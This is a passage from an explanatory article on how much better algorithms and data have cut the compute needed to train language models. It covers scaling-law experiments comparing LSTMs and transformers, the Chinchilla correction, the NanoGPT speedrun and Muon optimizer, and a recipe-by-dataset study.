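They tested a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter, which took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They tuned the learning rate for each variant and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5%, so all of these models were very weak. The table's values for SwiGLU and rotary encoding are from the study's first version.

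| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Gated unit (SwiGLU) instead of GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| Best instead of worst of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |
| RMS normalization before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| RMS instead of standard normalization, both before the layer | 1.09 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimizer | 1.67 |

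None of these changes saves a factor of 2. The optimizer result also depends on tuning. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses the same learning rate for all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step for each one. When the team processed more than 128 texts per step, SGD did very badly. With 64 texts per step and settings from a recent study of SGD, the gap narrowed to a factor of 1.67. With the usual larger batches, AdamW's saving would have looked far greater.

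The group also compared its results with published estimates. Papers that introduce a change tend to report a larger saving than later papers that include it as one of several baselines, and a larger saving than the group measured in its tests.

### Savings that do not multiply

Researchers who combine savings from different papers usually multiply them. Gundlach's group checked this by comparing an LSTM with a modern transformer that had all the tested improvements. At a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, while multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7.

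The group attributes this to the components of a design being suited to one another. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't fit that engine. An ablation that puts one old component into a modern transformer creates the same kind of mismatch, so it overstates what the modern component contributes.

It is less clear how far the combined saving falls short of the product of the individual savings. In the first version of the study, the group built a "retro" transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. The ablations predicted a combined saving of 3.43x. The fitted scaling laws gave 1.33x, but a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7x, much closer to the prediction. In Sanderson's experiments, the savings nearly multiplied. For the three helpful changes,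 the product was 3.65x in the smaller model and 1.92x in the larger one, and the measured savings were 3.48x and 1.80x.

In all of these tests, the combined saving was lower than the product of the individual savings, by 5% to more than 60%. Multiplying the savings claimed in ten papers therefore gives an upper limit on the total, often one that is much too high.

### The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers

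To see how savings change with scale, Gundlach's group trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at eight sizes each. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million. The group subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law to the best results for each amount of compute.

The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the post-2017 changes save a roughly constant share of compute over this range. Transformers trained with SGD also scaled at nearly the same rate as those trained with AdamW. The LSTM's exponent was lower, at 0.067 compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer.

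This small difference in exponents makes the compute gap much wider as the loss falls. At a loss of 5.3, the excess loss is 3.4, and the LSTM needs 7.9 times the transformer's compute. To lower the excess loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much compute, and an LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, to about 29 times.

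These exponents imply that the multiplier grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a multiplier of about 77, somewhat above the 20 to 50 that Sanderson's team derived from translation results.

It is also far above the 9.6 that Ho's team estimated for the transformer, even though that estimate was for a much larger run of 10^25 FLOP. The two methods treat scale differently. Ho's formula gave transformers a fixed proportional advantage in loss and let everything else improve steadily with time. If the transformer's lead actually grew with scale, that growth could appear in the fit as improvement over time.

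*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) provides independent evidence that the two designs scale differently. In a similar experiment on speech, the excess loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer was on course to overtake it. However, the ratio between the exponents is much smaller in speech than in language, so the multiplier would grow only 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

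### Correcting the split between parameters and text

The other large saving that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan's group recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Gundlach's group expresses this as parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much training text, and it beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU.

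Kaplan's group had gone wrong for several reasons. It left the embedding table out of the parameter count. It also gave every model the same warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, and copying both choices reproduces the group's recommendation. A long fixed warmup wastes much of a short run but hardly affects a long one, so short runs look worse than they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the group drew its conclusions from early stages of training rather than finished runs.

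Gundlach's group worked out the saving mathematically, without training new models. It assumed that the formula of Hoffmann's group gives the true loss, used it to predict the loss under Kaplan's split, and then calculated how little compute would reach the same loss with the best split. The result is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 · C · (28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.51

The expression in brackets is the excess loss under Kaplan's split. Its first term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and its second is the penalty for having too little text. The second falls so slowly that it dominates in large runs. Putting numbers into the formula gives these multipliers:

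| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving from the corrected split |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.01 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 2 × 10^23 | 9.4 |

The saving almost vanishes around 10^19 FLOP, where the two recommendations coincide, and grows beyond that point. The mistake wasted very little compute in the range that Kaplan's group tested, which helps explain why it lasted two years.

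The figure of 3.7 is less certain than the formula makes it look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published constants fit it poorly. With those constants, the best split for Chinchilla's training compute is about 90 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's group used 20. Holding the ratio at 20 lowers the saving only slightly, from 3.7 to about 3.4. The saving depends more on what developers would otherwise have done. *Resolving Discrepancies* gives the exponent that Kaplan's group fitted for parameters as 0.88, not 0.73, and with that value the saving at the same compute would be about 12.

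Developers did not follow the old rule exactly. With GPT-3's compute, the rule as Gundlach's group states it would have meant about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, the best split would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 3 times less compute, and the loss of a model that followed the rule with 11 times less. The correction therefore probably saved less in practice than the figure calculated for the largest models.

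### Rebuilding the historical total

Small-scale savings cannot account for the factor of 22,000 that Ho's team estimated. Gundlach's group measured a 7.9-fold saving from replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer. Multiplying this by rough literature estimates of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers gives about 76.

The group then extrapolated its scaling laws to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of the frontier in 2023, leaving out datasets and tokenizers because the evidence was too uncertain. The total came to a factor of 3,360. The switch to the transformer and the corrected split account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In the table, which breaks down the total, the figures for the transformer and for the other changes are calculated from the total, the 88% and the 3.7.

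| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | about 340 | 72% |
| Corrected split | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | about 2.7 | 12% |

The 2.7 is the product of the assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts and the 1.33 for the retro transformer's four components. By this account, all the other changes the group considered together saved less than a factor of 3.

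A 3,360-fold total saving over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 works out to about 2.1-fold a year. The earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger, a gap that better data, tokenizers or many small untested changes could explain. The group's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860, so the experiments are consistent with the earlier estimate but do little to confirm it.

The total has also changed since Gundlach and colleagues first published the study in November 2025, but they still gave the original total in their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

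| Result | November 2025 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| The same, predicted by multiplying separate savings | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| LSTM to modern transformer, loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| The same, at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Total by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The measured gaps rose, the extrapolated gaps fell, and the total gain halved. The two large changes account for nearly the same share of the gain as before, so the claim that most of the gain depends on scale is more certain than any estimate of how large the gain is.

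### The same models, improving and standing still

When savings depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which baseline design researchers choose. Suppose a developer keeps training the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer, using about four times more compute each year. Gundlach's group calculated that this design's compute multiplier over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, so a multiplier of 1,000 would become 1,630 after one year and about 2,660 after two. Its multiplier over a dense transformer stays at 2, a growth rate of 0%.

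Both rates are correct. An LSTM really would need 1.63 times as much compute again each year to keep up, even though the developer has discovered nothing new. Against a transformer with Kaplan's split, the rate changes with scale. It is about zero around 10^19 FLOP and more than 60% a year by 10^23 FLOP, according to the formula for the corrected split.

A trend measured against an old baseline is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates the difference using the study's first set of figures. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, so the compute needed halved about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency improved only 155-fold, a halving every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to the transformer.

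The Forethought analysis adds that the group may have understated scale dependence by treating the saving from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, since later fits found a larger saving that grows with compute. It also suggests that scale-dependent changes become easier to discover as compute grows. For example, in 2026 even a badly implemented transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so a laboratory that had missed the transformer would soon discover it.

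Because the savings grow with scale, promising designs are also harder to spot in small tests, where even the transformer's lead was less than 8-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better designs than small developers have.

### How much has changed since 2018

Steven Byrnes, in the post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concluded that changes to the core method since 2018 have probably saved less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year, apart from the one-time switch to the transformer and the corrected split, which fixed a mistake. Byrnes allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach's group had examined, and another 2 for changes it had not examined, which multiply to 9. These factors come from a reading of the literature, and the last is a guess.

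Byrnes checked this against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open program for training a model that matches GPT-2 on the CORE tasks. The training costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of almost 600. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, core methods for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better training text for 8. Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to make their product match the overall saving, so the check shows only that the account is possible.

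Byrnes first put the saving at a factor of 3 to 5 in his post, then raised it after readers objected that the field had produced more than 40 innovations and Gundlach's group had tested only about six. The readers pointed to many changes in DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and to the optimizer Muon, which one of them credited with a factor of about 2 by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that these changes were important but outside the study's scope. The study set out to explain Ho's estimate, which ends in the first half of 2023, and Muon and most of the DeepSeek changes came later. Its results are therefore weak evidence about progress since then.

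Another reader questioned whether Ho's team had confused growth in compute with better methods. The team's data included models from different years with similar amounts of compute, so a fit could in principle separate the two effects. The reader conceded that compute and release date are so closely correlated in the data that the result is very noisy.

### How far the small experiments reach

The main weakness of Gundlach's study is that its models were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM took less than 10^17 FLOP to train. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of the measured progress but objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude from runs this small. Gundlach's group had little compute, and nobody has repeated the comparison at a larger scale.

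Small differences in the exponents have large effects over such a wide range of compute. From 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP, the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens about 520-fold with the group's exponents and about 18-fold with those from the speech experiment. Both experiments support a growing gap, but their estimates of its size at the frontier differ by a factor of almost 30.

The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on which models define the frontier. The 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for 2023 comes from a trend line through many notable models rather than the largest ones. Chinchilla used about 45 times as much compute in 2022. At that scale, the same exponents would make the transformer's advantage over an LSTM about four times as large.

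The group may also have trained its LSTMs with poor settings. Researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs, while transformers have had years of tuning. The group took most of its settings from a 2017 study of a 10-million-parameter LSTM, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout is useful when text is scarce, but here removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the LSTM's scaling law, getting the same improvement by scaling up would take about 8 times the compute, which is as large as the entire gap to the transformer at the smallest scale.

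If another poor setting hurts every LSTM equally, the gap is too large by a constant factor but still grows. If it hurts larger LSTMs more, part of the growth could be an artefact. The group lowered this risk by tuning the learning rate for each design at four or more sizes, with equal effort. But its transformers became deeper as they grew, while every LSTM had a single layer because two layers had done worse at both the largest and the smallest size it tried.

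Other choices probably favoured the LSTM. All models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's training signal passed back through just 32 of them. Sequences this short hide much of the transformer's advantage in using distant tokens.

Ho still has doubts about the last few years, because models improved over the year before the review even though training compute hardly grew. Savings that appear only when compute grows cannot explain that improvement. Ho thinks better training data is the more likely cause, but the study could not test this because it measured loss on a fixed body of text.

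## 2024 to 2026: yearly rates from re-running old recipes

Gundlach's group studied progress only up to 2023 and used models much smaller than GPT-2. Others have since re-run whole model recipes near the scale of the smallest GPT-2, holding most other things fixed. A model recipe is the architecture, optimizer, initialization and training settings, but not the data. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, have been improving one recipe on fixed text since 2024. In a September 2026 experiment, a team trained models using recipes from seven successive years on datasets from the same seven years. Better recipes cut training compute by a factor of about 1.6 a year in the speedrun and 1.24 a year in the experiment.

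### The NanoGPT speedrun

The task is to train a language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out text is 3.28 or lower. The text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The target is the loss of Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. That reproduction trained on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, using about 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

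Keller Jordan founded the competition and set out its rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Contributors may change almost anything except the training and test token streams. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. Everyone publishes their code, so each record builds on the one before. Because the text, target loss and chips stay the same, the ratio between two record times is a compute multiplier, measured in chip time.

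The research organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the training time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025 but gives no dates. Jordan's log dates the first 21. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. In a post on 11 June 2026, Yiping Wang (2026) put the record at 79.7 seconds. The table combines these sources, and its factors leave out about five seconds that a change in the timing rules and a software update added in 2025.

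| Period | New records | Training time (seconds) | Average factor per record | Factor per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 24 November 2024 | 12 | 2,700 to 280 | 1.21 | 10 |
| 24 November 2024 to mid-July 2025 | 11 | 280 to 178 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Mid-July 2025 to 11 June 2026 | 59 | 178 to 80 | 1.014 | 1.6 |
| 11 June to 27 October 2026 | 9 | 80 to 40 | 1.08 | 2.5 |
| 28 October 2026 | 1 | 40 to 6.7 | 6.0 | not applicable |

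Until the summer of 2026, the savings per record shrank. Fifteen of the first 20 improvements cut the training time by more than 5%, but only two of the next 70 did. Between the second and third rows, the average saving per record fell from about 4% to about 1.4%, but the number of records per half-year rose from about 9 to 32, so the half-yearly factor stayed near 1.5.

The factor per record is the less reliable of the two measures, because contributors choose how many changes to put in one submission. The first record below three minutes combined five changes, while many later ones only made a single routine faster. The half-yearly factor avoids this problem but depends on how many contributors take part.

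The rapid gains of 2024 came mostly from adopting existing ideas. A METR researcher used an AI coding assistant to classify each record by the source of its main idea. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The biggest single steps included rotary position encoding with a better learning rate (a factor of 1.4), a group of changes that included squared ReLU (1.5), and PyTorch's FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention patterns (1.4).

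### The records of October 2026

Two records in the second half of 2026 were much larger improvements than the usual small steps. The earlier one cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds through several changes, including a new set of optimizers, fewer layers, lower-precision arithmetic and a table with 84.6 million rows of information about short token sequences. On 28 October, Brunborg reached 6.7 seconds by taking the idea of a table much further.

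An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Web text contains many recurring phrases, quotations and stock sentences, and a language model learns little from a passage it has seen only once or twice. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur one to five times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repeated phrases.

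This is a real saving under the task's rules, which allow any valid method of assigning probabilities to text, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about design. The table covers far more tokens than the network trains on, so much of the information reaches the model through the table, which a count of GPU FLOPs would not include. The new system also draws on more text than the 2024 baseline, which trained on 10 billion tokens. A large model trained on trillions of tokens may already predict many of these continuations, in which case the hints would help it less. Nobody seems to have tested this at larger scale.

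### Muon

The best-known idea from the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and collaborators introduced in October 2024. Muon and AdamW both compute updates from the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each parameter. AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole.

A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In a gradient matrix, a few directions may have large singular values and the rest small ones, so an ordinary update mostly changes the network along those few. Muon replaces the gradient, averaged over recent steps, with a matrix that has the same directions but singular values all close to 1. Computing the directions explicitly would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result using only matrix multiplications, which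 GPUs do quickly. It divides the gradient matrix by its overall size to get X and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

Each round changes a singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, a value that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77, and one that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70. The values do not settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this makes little difference. The developers chose the coefficients to make small values grow as quickly as possible, which keeps the number of rounds low.

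Jordan took several of these choices from an earlier competition to train image classifiers quickly. He got the idea of using this kind of iteration from a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. He reported that Adam, the method AdamW is based on, needs about 1.5 times as many tokens as Muon, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Muon has since been used to train GLM-4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both far larger than the speedrun's models.

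Estimates of Muon's saving have come down. Some researchers credited it with a factor of about 2, as one reader did in the debate over Byrnes's post. Chen and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found a factor of 1.4 over AdamW, across scales, when developers adjust the settings correctly for each model size. In the speedrun log, the record that introduced Muon and a refinement a week later together cut the time from 31.4 to 22.3 minutes, a similar factor of 1.41. Comparisons between optimizers are sensitive to tuning, as Gundlach's group found with SGD, so a poorly tuned AdamW baseline would make Muon's saving look larger than it is.

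Chen's group describes Muon's saving as scale-invariant. If that is right, Muon is an exception among tricks from small-scale competitions, many of which may help only at the size where contributors tuned them.

### A yearly rate from the speedrun

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 analysis by Hans Gundlach, converts the records into a yearly rate. Gundlach estimated, with the help of AI models, how many tokens and operations each record run used. The number of operations fell almost as fast as the training time. Speedups that don't remove operations, such as faster software or lower-precision arithmetic, added a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition up to early 2026.

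Jordan's own figures support this for the early records. By February 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. But three records from 2024 that changed little except how the chips did the work together cut the time by a factor of 1.3, which is more than 1.1. They upgraded PyTorch, stored intermediate results in a shorter number format and spread Muon's extra work across the GPUs. Either other changes made the chips less efficient, so that 1.1 is a net figure, or the estimated operation counts are somewhat off. Engineering again mattered more than 1.1 suggests in the summer and autumn of 2025. By the rough estimates in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, ten changes to the training method saved about 19 seconds and six engineering changes saved about 9.

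Gundlach treated the 45-minute baseline as the state of the art in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and spread the total saving over the seven years to 2026, which gives a factor of 1.61 a year. The contributors made these gains in less than two years, which would give a factor of more than 6 a year. Seven years is the more sensible period, because many of the early records combined techniques that other researchers had developed between 2019 and 2024.

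The speedrun rate is close to the 1.58 times a year that Gundlach's group had interpolated for training runs of about 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, however, his group's experiments imply a total saving of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times. He suggests that some of the speedrun's tricks are too specific to the benchmark and that his group's experiments probably missed some useful changes. According to METR, a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill also gives an annual rate of 1.6 to 1.7 for operations. The totals agree less well, with Whitfill estimating a 707-times speed-up since the original GPT-2 on fixed hardware, including faster software, and Gundlach estimating a reduction in cost of about 75 times.

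He also asked an AI model to assign each record to one category. Architecture accounts for the largest share of the saving, but that category covers most changes to the method other than the optimizer, including activation functions and skip connections, which carry one layer's output directly to a later layer. Most records improved only modestly on the previous one, and a few large steps account for much of the total saving. The categories are approximate because many records combine several changes.

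The analysis predates the records of October 2026. By the same arithmetic, the 39.9-second record would raise the yearly training speedup to a factor of about 1.8, and Brunborg's record would raise it to about 2.4. Brunborg's submission alone would therefore raise the yearly rate over the seven years by a third, and it is the submission least likely to represent what larger developers have gained.

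### Tuning to one size and one text

Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to work in large models, especially those that force extra structure on the network. His example is the logit softcap, which limits how large the model's raw scores for the next token can get. Contributors lowered the cap from 30 to 15 in January 2025 and gained 5%.

In October 2024, he also tested how well the whole recipe transfers to larger models by scaling the then-current version up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction of the same model, a 2.5-fold saving. At 124 million parameters, the same recipe was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. This suggests that about a quarter of the saving, on a logarithmic scale,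 did not carry over to a model 12 times larger, but the comparison is loose because the 2.5 figure is based on a benchmark score and the 3.5 figure on loss.

The speedrun's second track, for models of about 350 million parameters with a target loss of 2.92, shows the same pattern, with slightly smaller savings than the main track. Contributors made most of these savings in one step by scaling up the recipe from the smaller model, so the log does not show which changes transferred.

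Gundlach found no change in the speedrun whose saving clearly grows with scale, as the transformer's does. Some of the tricks may instead be "scale-specific", his colleague Zachary Brown's term for adjustments that work at only one model size, such as a particular learning-rate schedule. Contributors have tuned the recipe for two years against one text, one model size and one target loss, so some of the saving probably comes from such adjustments. The log also cannot show large savings that appear only at scale, so the speedrun's rate could overstate or understate what larger developers have gained.

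### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

The speedrun keeps the text fixed, so it can't measure the effect of better data. The September 2026 experiment measured recipes and data together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one published recipe and one public dataset to represent what developers knew at the time. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The changes between them include rotary position encoding, RMS normalization, gated feed-forward layers, better learning-rate schedules and more careful initialization. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

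The team trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, it varied the number of parameters to find the split between model size and tokens that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. All the models used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. To avoid handicapping the old recipes, the team tuned the peak learning rate for each one at several model sizes and used a formula to set it for other sizes. For OLMo-2, it used Ai2's published settings.

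Losses are not comparable between models trained on different text, so the team scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. It plotted each combination's score against compute, then calculated the multipliers from the lowest compute at which each newer combination reached the 2019 baseline's score.

At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the 2019 recipe, and the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0. Over six years, these are yearly factors of 1.24 for recipes (error range 1.19 to 1.29) and 1.51 for data (1.45 to 1.57). The reported 3.24 times more gain from data is the ratio of the two six-year multipliers. Because the savings multiply, they are better compared on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

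The joint improvement was much smaller than the product of the two separate ones. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 cut the compute needed by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in total, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 3.7 times from the recipe and 12 times from the data gives 44. A developer who had already switched to the newer data would therefore save only about a further 1.25 times by adopting the newer recipe. The team nevertheless describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. It trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But additive effects on scores imply that compute savings multiply only if the curves of score against the logarithm of compute are all straight lines with the same slope. The gap between 15 and 44 suggests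 that they are not, so the joint measurement is a better estimate of the total saving.

### Noise and scale

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and some of the results are odd. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, a successor to GPT-2, beat GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where it did worse despite a lower loss on a common text. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks are questions in English prose, which much of the Pile does not resemble. The multipliers for both are extrapolations. The team trained at least three copies of each model for its scaling curves, with different random seeds, but only one copy of each of the 49 combinations. It warns that the true uncertainty for recipes is larger than its error ranges, because it could tune few settings besides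 the learning rate.

The team expects both numbers to be different at the frontier, where recipe improvements probably matter more. Several of these improvements, including the normalization changes in OLMo-2, keep large training runs stable, but small runs rarely become unstable anyway. Others, such as grouped-query attention, save memory when a model generates text, a benefit that training compute does not measure. The team argues that recipe research mainly contributed by making much larger runs possible, so the factor of 3.7 understates its value.

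Better data may save less compute for large models than for small ones. A small model can store little, so training it on high-quality pages helps a lot, but a large model has room for more. Frontier developers also train on up to 100 times as many tokens as would minimise training compute, because a smaller, longer-trained model is cheaper to run. Strict filtering leaves too little text for this, so developers would have to repeat the text dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. Better filtering also cannot keep producing savings forever, because most of the datasets are selections from the same finite web crawl.

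### Whether most progress is data progress

Some researchers conclude that better data explains most of the gains that others credit to algorithms, a view associated with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The factor of 12 is the most direct evidence for this view so far. The view also fits Ho's fitted formula, where almost all the estimated improvement appeared as a falling need for text. It could also explain why models kept improving in years when training compute hardly grew.

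Gundlach doubts that the text itself improved as much as such comparisons suggest. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content, and the smallest with fewer than 10 billion. OpenAI had used about 100 billion, so the saving looks like 3 to 10 times. But OpenAI had only about 10 billion distinct tokens and trained on them ten times or more, and repeated text teaches a model less than new text. OpenAI also split its compute less well between parameters and tokens. By this argument, it could have saved much of its compute by collecting more text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that quality alone, for a fixed amount of text, was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

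Repetition cannot explain much of the factor of 12, though, because at 10^19 FLOP a model that trains on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter sees 6 to 12 billion tokens, roughly one pass through OpenWebText. The benchmark more likely explains the difference. Filters that favour educational pages select text that resembles the questions in multiple-choice tests, so they may improve those scores more than the model's general ability. Gundlach makes this point about HellaSwag and is more willing to credit data for progress on specialised benchmarks.

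The evidence therefore supports the view that data mattered more than design for small models judged on multiple-choice questions. It is weaker for models judged on loss, the measure used to estimate most of the savings from design, because any fixed test text favors models trained on similar text.

### Checking the total against nanochat

Karpathy's program nanochat, which Byrnes used to check his own estimate, can also be used to check the combined savings at a larger scale. It matches the largest GPT-2 for about $73, almost 600 times less than in 2019, which is an average drop of 2.5 times a year. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's accounting, in which OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, while nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight H100s in January 2026 to reach a slightly higher CORE score. A week later, Karpathy had cut the time to 2.76 hours, and AI agents have since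 found further speed-ups.

Only part of the 600-fold saving comes from the recipe and the data. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the same model cost $672 and, by Gundlach's estimate, used about a third of the original's operations. nanochat costs 9.2 times less than that reproduction on the same type of chip. If all of that 9.2-fold saving came from needing fewer operations, the recipe and data together have cut operations by a factor of about 28 since 2019. The remaining factor of about 21 would then have come from cheaper hardware and from software that uses the chips better. Byrnes's guesses of 5 for core methods and 8 for data give a combined factor of 40.

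Both figures are above the factor of 15 from the September experiment, which covered recipes and data together. Training GPT-2 took roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP, 90 times the experiment's largest budget, so if savings grow with scale, that could explain some of the gap. nanochat also benefits from another year of progress, and many of its improvements came from the speedrun. The results roughly agree, which makes a combined saving of 15 to 40 times plausible for models of this size, but they don't show how much of the saving comes from recipes and how much from data.

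### Why the yearly rates differ

| Measurement | What improves | Measure of quality | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 experiment, 2019 to 2025 | Recipe | Benchmark scores | 1.24 |
| September 2026 experiment, 2019 to 2025 | Data | Benchmark scores | 1.51 |
| September 2026 experiment, 2019 to 2025 | Recipe and data | Benchmark scores | 1.57 |
| Gundlach on the speedrun, 2019 to 2026 | Recipe | Loss | 1.61 |
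| nanochat, 2019 to 2026 | Recipe, data, software and hardware | Benchmark scores | 2.5 (in cost) |

The two yearly rates for recipes, 1.24 and 1.61, compound to factors of 3.7 and 17 over six years. Scale cannot explain the difference between the rates, because the speedrun's baseline and the experiment's largest runs both used close to 10^19 FLOP.

One reason for the difference is that the two end with different kinds of recipe. The experiment ends with OLMo-2, which was built to train models of many sizes reliably and still uses AdamW. The speedrun ends with whatever was fastest in early 2026. That includes Muon, whose factor of 1.4 equals about a year and a half of progress at the experiment's rate, and dozens of tricks that no general-purpose recipe has adopted. Some of these tricks will prove useful elsewhere, and the rest are tuning for the speedrun itself.

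The starting points also differ. In the experiment, the team had tuned the 2019 recipe's learning rate with modern methods, so better tuning does not count as progress. It does count in the speedrun, where the first improvement on the baseline, a factor of 1.4, came from a tuned learning rate and rotary position encoding together.

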